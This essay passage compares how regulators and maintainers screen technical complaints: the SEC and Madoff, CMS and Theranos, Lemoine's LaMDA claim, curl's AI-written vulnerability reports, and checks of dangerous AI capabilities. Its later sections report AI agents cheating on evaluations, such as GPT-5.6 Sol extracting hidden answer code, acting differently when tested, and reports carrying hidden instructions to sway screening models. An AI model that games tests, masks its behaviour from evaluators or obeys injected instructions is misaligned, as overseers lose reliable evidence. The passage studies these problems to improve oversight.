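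Once SEC staff had decided that Madoff's offence was running an unregistered advisory business, they could probably explain away evidence of fraud. *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (Insurance Journal, 2009) quotes an SEC investigator who wrote in May 2006 that the team was not telling anyone it had found anything improper, "except for his lies to us, of course". A man hiding an unregistered business might well lie about it, so the lies did not necessarily mean that the trades were fake. Madoff agreed to register, which corrected that violation. In November 2007 staff recommended closing the case and recorded that they had found no evidence of fraud.

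### Earlier clearances as evidence

When the 2005 complaint arrived in New York, a manager replied that the examiners had already looked into some of the same issues. Peter Lamore (2005), an examiner who had just inspected Madoff's firm, emailed a colleague that he didn't believe they had "missed anything". Three days later, after reading Markopolos's analysis, Lamore (2005) wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money and was "on a fishing expedition", and that he now felt "much better that he [Markopolos] is incorrect".

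Lamore then joined the investigation as its trading expert. The choice made sense because he had a strong reputation and knew the firm. But he had also cleared Madoff earlier, so the team was asking him to check his own conclusion.

Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, in which her lawyers defended her to the Inspector General, shows how much the clearance mattered. The examiners had told her team that Madoff really was trading, and that Markopolos didn't realise the trades took place in Europe. A Ponzi scheme of this kind involves no real trades, so the assurance seemed to refute his main claim, although nobody had confirmed the trades with anyone outside the firm.

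An earlier examination is evidence only about the things it could have detected. In an invented example, a screener gives a 20% chance to a Ponzi scheme, 30% to front-running and 50% to an honest business before the examination. An examination designed to catch front-running would usually clear both an honest firm and a Ponzi scheme that made no trades.

| Possibility | Before the examination | Chance that the examination finds nothing | After |
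|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi scheme | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Front-running | 30% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Honest business | 50% | 90% | 62.5% |

The clean result makes a Ponzi scheme slightly more likely, because it mostly rules out the competing explanation. The New York staff concluded that it made a Ponzi scheme less likely.

The SEC and Madoff's investors could also reassure each other without either having confirmed any trades. Kotz found that the SEC's examinations reassured hesitant investors, and that Madoff himself mentioned the examinations when people had doubts. Meaghan Cheung's team at the SEC was reassured by Fairfield Greenwich, the firm behind Madoff's largest feeder fund, which said it regularly audited his operations and had no concerns.

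### Status and tone

A reader who can't follow an argument can still form an opinion of the people involved. Madoff had been chairman of NASDAQ and had served on SEC advisory committees. According to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, staff thought he didn't fit the profile of a Ponzi scheme operator, and one examiner was reminded how well connected he was. Kotz found no improper connection that influenced the work and no interference by senior officials. Madoff's standing probably mattered mainly because it made the allegation hard to believe.

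Markopolos had no such standing. According to the forum post *Mr Madoff and His Ponzi Fund*, SEC staff noted in January 2006 that his complaint lacked specific facts about a Ponzi scheme. The complaint listed about 30 warning signs, but most were inferences from published figures, and a reader who took "facts" to mean documents or witnesses might not have counted them.

The tone of his first submission can't have helped. He told the SEC that it would never have uncovered the fraud on its own, said that he deserved any reward, and offered to go undercover with a new identity and a disguise. But he also labelled hearsay as hearsay, admitted that he had no inside knowledge, and listed the possibility that Madoff was simply talented and that he himself was "an idiot for wasting your time". He gave the prices and contract counts he had used, so anyone could repeat the calculation. A reader judging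 him by his manner could have found reasons to trust him or to dismiss him.

Meaghan Cheung's lawyers dispute Harry Markopolos's account of her as dismissive. They say she thought the allegations significant, started work at once and asked the SEC's economists for help, which came slowly and was of little use. Her branch was short of lawyers, and the agency's confidentiality policy discouraged staff from questioning many outsiders. These are fair points and may explain why the team didn't interview more people, but they don't explain why it failed to follow up on the NASD's reply, which it had already requested and received.

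### The Theranos laboratory

In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, complained to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories. Theranos claimed that its own machine, the Edison, could run tests on a few drops of blood. Cheung reported that the laboratory kept testing patients on Edisons that were failing quality control, and that staff left out unfavorable readings so that the machines would pass.

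To run a quality-control check, a laboratory tests a sample with a known value on the machine and checks whether the result falls within a permitted range. The laboratory has to keep records of these checks, and an inspector can compare them with the dates on which patients got results. The inspector can therefore examine the complaint without understanding how an Edison works or whether it is physically possible to measure so much from so little blood.

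CMS inspected the laboratory in Newark, California, that autumn. BioSpace's *Federal Health Regulators Release Lightly Redacted Theranos Report with More Details* reports that 29% of the quality-control checks on Edison machines in October 2014 fell outside Theranos's own acceptable range. Laboratories commonly set these ranges so that a working machine falls outside them about 5% of the time. If Theranos did so, a working machine would fail 6 or more checks out of 20 in about one of every 3,000 sets. *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016) adds that 81 patients received blood-cell results without adequate quality control in one six-month period.

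In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its laboratory posed an immediate danger to patients, and cited federal standards on testing systems and the laboratory director's duties (G2 Intelligence, *CMS Issues Deficiency Letter to Theranos*). In March the agency proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate, fine the company $10,000 a day and bar its owners from running a laboratory for two years (Dark Daily, 2016). On 7 July it imposed sanctions, including the two-year ban (The Dark Report, *Theranos Now Scrambling To Save What It Can*, 2016).

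Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on several accusations in the press, including that managers told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble and that an employee had deleted quality-control data. The lack of findings does not show that the accusations were false. Laboratory records can show that a test went ahead after a failed check, but they may not show who ordered it, and deleted readings may leave no trace.

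The inspection's results also weren't due to the complaint alone. In its letter about the sanctions, CMS (2016) called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly routine. The *Wall Street Journal* published its first exposé of Theranos in October 2015, before the inspection was over, which gave the inspectors a further reason to be thorough.

CMS could enter the laboratory and read its records, and the SEC could inspect Madoff's firm and did so repeatedly, so legal powers are unlikely to explain the different outcomes. CMS had inspectors who knew laboratories, and written standards for what to compare with what. SEC examiners apparently had no rule requiring them to confirm trades with an outsider. In 2009 Kotz was considering one that would require staff to verify a sample of trading or balance data with independent parties whenever an examination involved a specific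 allegation of fraud.

Erika Cheung's allegation also matched an offence that the inspectors dealt with every day. If she had written that the Edison could never work, as Markopolos wrote that Madoff's results could never be real, the inspectors would have faced a much harder question. They might have treated it as a question about quality control, which in this case would still have led them to the problem. Fortune (2016) noted that the poor precision CMS found might mean the company's methods didn't work well enough for some kinds of test.

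### An engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible-AI group, told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, the company's unreleased conversational model, was sentient. He had been testing since the previous autumn whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He raised the matter inside the company first, and published a long transcript after the story came out. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July, citing breaches of its confidentiality rules. Most researchers who commented publicly also rejected his claim.

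A screener would have rated Lemoine highly on sincerity, because he risked his job, and on access, because he had spent months with a system that few outsiders had used. But even if he reported LaMDA's output accurately, he could have misinterpreted it.

A screener could have tested part of Lemoine's evidence. The published transcript combined several conversations, and Lemoine had edited his own questions, so the screener could have asked for the complete logs. The screener could also have checked LaMDA's statements about itself. When Lemoine asked what gave it pleasure, its answer included spending time with friends and family, though it had neither. This suggests the model was producing what a person would typically say, whether or not it was true.

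The most useful test would have been to change the questions. Lemoine had raised the subject by telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people to know it was sentient. When the *Post*'s reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the answer she wanted. If that explains the denial, LaMDA may also have given Lemoine the answer he wanted, so its claims to be sentient can't carry much weight either.

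If these tests had gone against Lemoine, they would have shown that the transcript was poor evidence, but not that LaMDA had no experiences. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, so the likelihood ratio for such a description is close to 1. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long derived fourteen indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and judged that no existing AI system was a strong candidate. Their approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and scientists doubt. Anyone checking Lemoine's claim therefore had no equivalent of the DTC to ask and no permitted range to compare with a log.

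A screener could most accurately have recorded that the evidence did not support the claim and that no accepted test could decide it. Marking the claim "false" would have overstated what was known, and a screener who wrote only "unproven" would have left out that a second transcript from another engineer would add almost nothing.

Lemoine told the *Post* that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. A screener who dismissed him because he sounded eccentric would have agreed with most experts and reached the right result, but for a bad reason. The same screener would probably also have dismissed the man who offered to investigate Madoff in disguise, whose warnings about Madoff were correct.

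### The objection from hindsight

These cases are well known because of how they turned out, so they are a poor guide to how often expert complaints are right. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 technical complaints like Markopolos's and closes them all, although 5 are true. Those 5 may lead to hearings and published emails. The other 995 files are never published, partly because publishing them would be unfair to the people accused. Someone who studied only the published files would conclude that technical complaints are nearly always right and that screeners are wrong to doubt them.

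Meaghan Cheung's lawyers made a version of this argument, and it weakens some criticisms of the SEC. Staff had grounds to be wary of a stranger who wanted a reward and offered two incompatible theories. Professional opinion on Madoff was also divided. Kotz found that numerous private firms, with no power to demand records, had looked at the same warning signs and judged it unwise to invest with him. But other professional investors gave him billions.

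One way to allow for hindsight is to ask which of the staff's decisions would have been mistakes even if Madoff had been honest. In that case, the staff would have been right to doubt Markopolos. They would still have been wrong to ignore the institution that reported no activity in Madoff's account, because an honest firm's trades should appear in the account that clears them. The examiners may have asked about the wrong account, but they could have found that out by sending another letter. Letting Lamore judge his own examination would also have been unwise, even if it had been sound.

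To estimate how often technical complaints are right, an agency could take a random sample of those it has closed, have specialists who don't know the outcomes assess them, and publish the totals without naming anyone. The totals would still leave out the many sincere misjudgments that are never reported. For example, an engineer might misread a transcript, but a colleague might correct her before she files a report.

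## Software vulnerability reports and the demand for reproducible proof

To test Markopolos's claim, SEC staff would have had to ask other firms whether Madoff's trades had taken place. Software maintainers can often test a stranger's claim on their own computers. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for instance to read someone else's data. The person reporting it can send a proof of concept, or reproducer, a short program or set of inputs that triggers the flaw. If it works when the maintainers run it, they don't need to know who the reporter is or whether the reporter is honest.

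Despite this, screening became much harder in 2025 and 2026, first because language models wrote convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and then because they found more real flaws than maintainers could handle. The curl project has documented both problems. curl is a free tool for transferring data over networks, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder and lead developer is Daniel Stenberg. In September 2025, seven experienced maintainers assessed the vulnerability reports it received, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

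### From report to published fix

Maintainers check that the report concerns their software and describes something they treat as a security problem. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives examples of what doesn't count, so people can check before submitting a report.

Reviewers check whether someone has already reported the flaw. Duplicates are common now that many people run the same AI tools on the same code. *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, describes how reports of the same flaw can arrive several days in a row.

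To reproduce a reported flaw, reviewers run the proof of concept, question the reporter and work out which conditions trigger the flaw. At the curl project, assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several people.

**Severity.** They estimate how much harm the flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it.

**Fix.** They write a correction and find out which release introduced the flaw, so that users can tell whether their version has it.

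**Disclosure.** They publish an advisory, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. If the flaw is serious, they keep the details private until a fix is ready, to prevent attackers from using them before then.

When curl's team rejects a report, it tells the reporter why. It eventually publishes every report, valid or not, so outsiders can look for any that it wrongly rejected. It will also reassess a rejected report if someone offers a convincing argument, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. The SEC doesn't explain its decisions to people who send it tips, nor does it publish the tips.

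### What a severity score measures

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and what access the attacker needs beforehand. Other questions cover whether the attacker could read data, alter it or stop the system from working. A formula turns the answers into a score.

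Two scorers can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about severity. If a flaw appears only with an unusual combination of settings, one scorer may assume those settings are in use and rate it as serious, while another may rate it as minor because few people would choose them. Severity is even harder to judge for software like curl, because other programs build it in and use it in different ways. curl's maintainers refuse to use CVSS and instead choose between low, medium, high and critical, and they write in their policy that "deciding between four different severity levels is hard enough for us".

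People who report software vulnerabilities tend to overstate their severity. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team could quickly place over 90% of recent years' submissions below "high" severity, and that researchers almost never understate a problem. A reporter's claim that a flaw is critical is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### Invented reports, then too many real ones

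Slides from a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), examine one machine-written report. The function named as the source of the flaw did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the record of a debugging session was fabricated. Trying to reproduce the crash would have revealed this, but only after someone had read a confident, polite and technical-looking document.

curl paid rewards for vulnerabilities at the time, so a made-up report took little effort and might earn money. The maintainers closed the reward programme at the end of January 2026. They had concluded that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The project also left HackerOne, the commercial platform that collected its reports, but it returned in March, still without rewards,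 because the code-sharing site GitHub had not worked well enough as a replacement.

By then the reports had changed. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities as 15–16%, at or slightly above the 2024 level, before the flood of AI reports. A further 30% described ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, so nearly half of all reports identified something worth fixing. A report arrived every 24 hours on average, compared with every 50 hours in 2025. By June the project had confirmed almost as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in the previous three years combined (Elektroniktidningen's *Curl tar sommarledigt mitt i apokalypsen*).

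In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI to some extent. He no longer calls these reports "slop", because they are typically accurate, though much too long.

Accurate reports take more time than bad ones, since maintainers can't dismiss them at a glance. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them (*curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg, 2026). The project accepted no reports from 1 July to 3 August, as *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) had announced. About ten reports arrived each day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. If each one took two people four hours each, ten would take 80 hours of work a day, while seven maintainers working eight hours each on nothing else would have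 only 56.

### The national database

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts fell behind even though they processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

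The problem has worsened since. The catalogue grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, and in the spring a Cisco engineer forecast 70,135 for 2026. The actual number had passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. At their 2025 rate, NIST's analysts could process at most 42% of those entries. AI tools are uncovering flaws that had long gone unnoticed, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year.

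In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to process every reported software vulnerability. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the new priorities: flaws that attackers have already used, flaws in software that the federal government runs, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. NIST labels the rest "Not Scheduled", though anyone can request a review by email.

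These criteria rank flaws by likely harm, regardless of how convincing each entry is. That is reasonable here, because another organisation has normally assessed a flaw before it gets a CVE number. A regulator reading raw tips would also have to judge whether each one was true.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number has supplied one. Computer Weekly's *Surging CVE disclosures force NIST to shake up workflows* notes that these organisations include software makers such as Microsoft. The change avoids duplicate work, but it also removes a second opinion from someone with no stake in the product.

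### What a working reproducer proves

In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked for this by joining OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important free software for flaws. The findings came with reproducers. The maintainers' verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026):

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
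|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports were right that something in curl behaved incorrectly, and most of the mistakes were about whether it mattered.

Like the accountant's shipping record, a reproducer nearly rules out fabrication, but someone who sincerely misjudges a bug can supply one too. Running it shows that curl misbehaves under certain conditions, but not that anyone would use curl under those conditions or that an attacker would gain anything. In this batch, ordinary bugs came with reproducers just as the vulnerabilities did, so having one did little to distinguish the two (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

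The 11% isn't directly comparable with the spring's 15–16%, because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for the lowest severity level. They also have a reason to classify a report as an "ordinary bug", since they must write and publish an advisory for each confirmed vulnerability. The verdicts are public, so outsiders can check them.

An earlier scan with Mythos, another Anthropic model, had a similar result on a smaller scale. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after some hours of work the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability. Three of the other four were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

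Even so, ignoring machine-made reports would have been a serious mistake. Anthropic later reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl, which Stenberg mentioned in his newsletter of 14 November 2026. In May, he had noted that the project had not published a vulnerability of that severity since October 2023.

### What the remedies cost an honest newcomer

A project could refuse to read any report that lacks a working reproducer. This rule would have stopped the report of the invented crash, and a program could run the reproducer on an isolated machine before anyone read the text. The rule would burden newcomers less than it once did, because Stenberg recalls that producing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". It would still exclude some honest reporters, because a flaw that depends on precise timing or an unusual computer may not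 appear when someone else runs the reproducer.

Reputation scores add points for accepted reports and deduct them for rejected ones, so maintainers can read high scorers' reports first. A project that reads reports only from people with a record gives newcomers no way to build one. But if it gives every newcomer a few trial reports, someone with a terrible record can open a new account and get a fresh trial. Reputation therefore filters well only when a new identity is hard to obtain, which is a problem for anyone who needs to stay anonymous. Like the Admiralty code's letter grades, it also does little for people who report only once.

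A deposit makes incorrect reports cost the reporter money. Suppose curl asked for $50 and returned it only for confirmed vulnerabilities. At the spring 2026 confirmation rate, the average reporter would lose about $42 per report. If curl also returned the deposit for ordinary bugs, the average loss would fall to about $27. But a deposit deters people who doubt themselves, and they aren't necessarily the ones who are wrong. A firm that scans hundreds of projects can treat lost deposits as a business expense, while a student who has found one flaw may decide not to report it. Paying also usually reveals the reporter's identity.

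curl tried several sanctions in the period of invented reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and three or four did before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open another account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the reports. Shaming probably costs an honest newcomer the most, because someone unsure of their finding has to risk ridicule to send it. And a ban on AI assistance would now exclude every report that curl receives.

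When a project removes rewards, newcomers lose the money, which matters most to those who can't afford to work unpaid. It is hard to tell whether removing rewards helped curl. The invented reports stopped soon afterward, but maintainers of many other projects saw the same change, and Stenberg credits better AI tools more than anything else. Money may well have prompted many of the invented reports of 2025, but after the rewards ended, the total number of reports doubled.

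Limiting how many submissions each person can have under review burdens newcomers much less. In October 2026, curl lowered its limit on open proposed code changes to two per contributor. A similar limit on reports would not affect someone with a single report to send. It would slow down people like the SEC's two high-volume filers, at least until they opened more accounts.

Since 26 October curl has also asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that volunteers can help assess them. Each report still takes as much work to assess, and attackers get slightly longer to exploit each flaw. A regulator could hardly do the same, because publishing unchecked tips would expose both the senders and the people they accuse.

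### Letting a model sort the reports

Machines can also help recipients by ranking reports or rejecting the weakest. Studies of this often use reports whose outcomes are already known. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined why reviewers reject reports and whether language models can help them decide, using 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, 8,542 valid and 1,400 invalid.

About 86% of those reports were valid, so a program that called every report valid would be right 86% of the time but useless as a filter. At curl, only about 15% of reports prove to be vulnerabilities. As an illustration with invented figures, a model might screen 1,000 reports from each source and accept 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones.

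| Source of the reports | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports accepted | Share of accepted reports that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% valid, as in the HackerOne collection | 773 | 42 | 95% |
| 15% valid, as at curl | 135 | 255 | 35% |

The model is equally good in both rows. An agency that bought it because of the results in the first row would be disappointed to get those in the second. Before relying on such a tool, the agency should test it on a sample of all the reports it receives, including those that nobody would choose to publish.

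Maintainers might also use a model to judge severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, another reward platform, for which the software's makers and the researchers had already agreed on full CVSS ratings. It included models small enough for a company to run itself, since a company may not want to send details of an unfixed flaw to an outside service. It also compared the models with a method based on word frequencies and with a rule that always gives the most common rating. A model that cannot beat these simple baselines has learned nothing useful about severity.

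*Narratives Mislead* found that the models misjudged severity, and it connects this to how people write reports. A phrase such as "could lead to remote code execution" conveys urgency whether or not the evidence supports it. The paper also distinguishes random errors from consistent exaggeration. Random errors move reports both up and down the ranking. If a model consistently overrates alarming language, alarming reports move ahead of soberly written ones, which rewards exaggeration. An agency could check for this by rewriting old reports in calmer and more dramatic language, without changing the facts, and seeing whether the scores change.

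Good writing used to be a reasonable clue that a report was sound, because people who wrote well had often analysed the flaw carefully. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how inexperienced and malicious senders can now produce reports in the expected form, complete with error logs and familiar vulnerability patterns. A screening model trained on past reports to recognise good ones will tend to score these highly. It may give a low score to a true report of a kind not found in its training data, as it might have done with the tip that argued from the number of options in existence. A sender can also hide instructions to the model in the text, such as an order to rate the report as urgent.

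A safer use for software is to check facts that don't depend on how a report is written. A program can search the code for the function that a report blames, and it would have found no such function in the case of the invented report. It can also group reports of the same flaw. A regulator could use software to check whether a named company exists and whether an attachment has been submitted before. Ten matching reports may amount to a single finding if the senders used the same AI tool.

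### When the reporter cannot send the proof

Anyone can download curl's source code, so the maintainers and the reporter can test exactly the same code. An unreleased AI model runs on its developer's computers, and an engineer who has seen it do something dangerous usually cannot attach a copy of the model to a report. The files are very large and closely guarded, and taking them could be a crime. Even for someone with access to the model, a test result is harder to reproduce than a software flaw, because the result may depend on the tools and instructions the engineer used.

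The demonstration may also be dangerous. Code that reproduces a software flaw can do much less harm once users install the fix, but working instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous even if the model that wrote them is later corrected. Sending those instructions to an agency might be unlawful, and an agency that demanded such evidence would accumulate a collection that criminals would want to steal.

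If an AI regulator refused to read reports without a reproducer, outsiders could still send prompts that produce alarming results from models already on sale, and anyone with a subscription could check them. But most engineers who work on unreleased models could not comply, so the regulator would lose most of the warnings it could get before a release.

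## What it takes to check a claim of a dangerous AI capability

An engineer who is worried about a model may not be able to send it to a regulator, but she can still explain where the evidence is. Someone then has to examine the model, or the records of its tests, at the company that built it. The difficulty depends on the claim. "Our model is dangerous" might mean that the model broke into another company's computers last week, that it scored above a limit in a test, or that it will be able to help terrorists by next summer.

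### Five kinds of claim

Most reports about AI capabilities would make at least one of five claims. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small team of specialists with the developer's cooperation.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Who holds the evidence | Time for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withheld or altered a test result | Original output that differs from the reported result, with no good reason on file | Matching output, or a correction under a rule that predates the result | The developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | Days to two weeks |
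| An incident occurred | Logs and transcripts that agree with the victim's records | Complete logs for the period, without the event | The developer and the victim | Days for the event, weeks or months for its cause |
| A safeguard promised in public is absent | System settings, or a harmless trial request that gets through | A safeguard that works on the right system and was running on the right date | The developer; for a released model, partly anyone with an account | Hours to two weeks |
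| A model has a certain ability | Repeated success on new tasks, without cheating | Repeated failure despite skilled and persistent attempts | The developer has the model; a few specialists can test it | Weeks to months |
| A model will soon have it | A trend that appears on several measures | A trend that flattens, or that appears on only one measure | Mostly the developer, which has results for unreleased models | Months for an estimate |

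Claims about results, incidents and safeguards can be checked against records. Two competent people who read the complete files should agree on the answer, even if they don't understand how the model works. Inspectors at Theranos could similarly compare failed quality checks with the dates of patients' results. Claims about what a model can do, now or soon, require interpretation, because people can agree on every score and still disagree about what the scores mean.

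Many reports will combine a claim about what a model can do with a claim about what the company did. If an engineer writes that a model can help people make weapons and that managers hid the test result, a regulator could find out within days what happened to the result, long before anyone could determine what the model can do.

Confirming what a company wrote can leave open whether it is true, as a recent dispute about Anthropic shows. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup but considered a higher figure plausible. Anyone with both versions could confirm in an hour that the wording differed.

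METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and saw extensive internal data, but could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that they had, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have passed a threshold the company calls "dramatic acceleration".

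Forecasts take longer to check. METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

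Those 27 person-weeks produced an estimate of the current speed. To predict when a model will have a particular ability, a forecaster must also assume that the speed will continue and decide what score corresponds to that ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

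### How a test can mislead an honest observer

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. An engineer can report the score accurately and still overestimate or underestimate what the model can do.

Tests understate a model's ability when elicitation (the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out what it can do) is weak. Chance can also mislead testers. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in one of every 20 attempts on average. An engineer who sees a success may report that the model can do the task, while a colleague who repeats the test ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. A regulator should therefore ask how many attempts the engineer made, and should not treat a few failed repetitions as a refutation. An attacker able to make 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

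Contaminated test items can make a model look more capable than it is. If the questions and answers were in its training data, the model may be recalling the answers instead of working them out. Suppose it has seen 30 of 100 questions and gets all of those right, but only 40% of the rest. It scores 58%. If the company's threshold is 50%, an engineer would honestly report that the model had exceeded it, although the model would get about 40% on new questions.

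The scoring can also be wrong. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. On that estimate, a model that solved every solvable task would score only 60–70%, and someone who didn't know some tasks were impossible would underestimate the model.

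Impossible tasks also encourage cheating, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) found that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish them or appear to. A model may therefore pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

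Engineers often test a different version of a model from the one customers use. Developers may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests to find out what the underlying model can do. An engineer who has watched the unfiltered version answer such a request has seen a real capability, but the product may still block that request. A product's refusals also don't show that the underlying model lacks the ability.

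Even a valid score measures only performance on the test, not the harm that the capability would lead to. Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier to test than doing the work, and someone who wants to cause harm also needs materials, equipment and time.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It isn't how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

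GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
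| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have done the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

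The best rule for scoring cheating attempts depends on the claim. If someone reports that the model can do seven weeks of a programmer's work unsupervised, its cheating is no evidence that it can. But if someone reports that the model can defeat the controls around it, the cheating attempts are the relevant evidence, and scoring them as failures would hide that evidence.

Two honest employees could therefore send a regulator opposite reports about the same test. One might write that the company had played down a 270-hour result, and the other that the model's 11-hour result was unremarkable. A screener who asked each of them how they had treated the model's cheating would find that they agreed about the data.

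METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was reasonable, but the conclusion depended partly on figures from the company under evaluation. A regulator with more time could ask for the shortcuts to be removed and the affected tasks rerun.

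### A laboratory trial with novices

Many reports about biological weapons will rest on test scores, so it matters whether high scores mean that a model can help someone in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

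The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a modest reduction in success, no effect, and more than a doubling.

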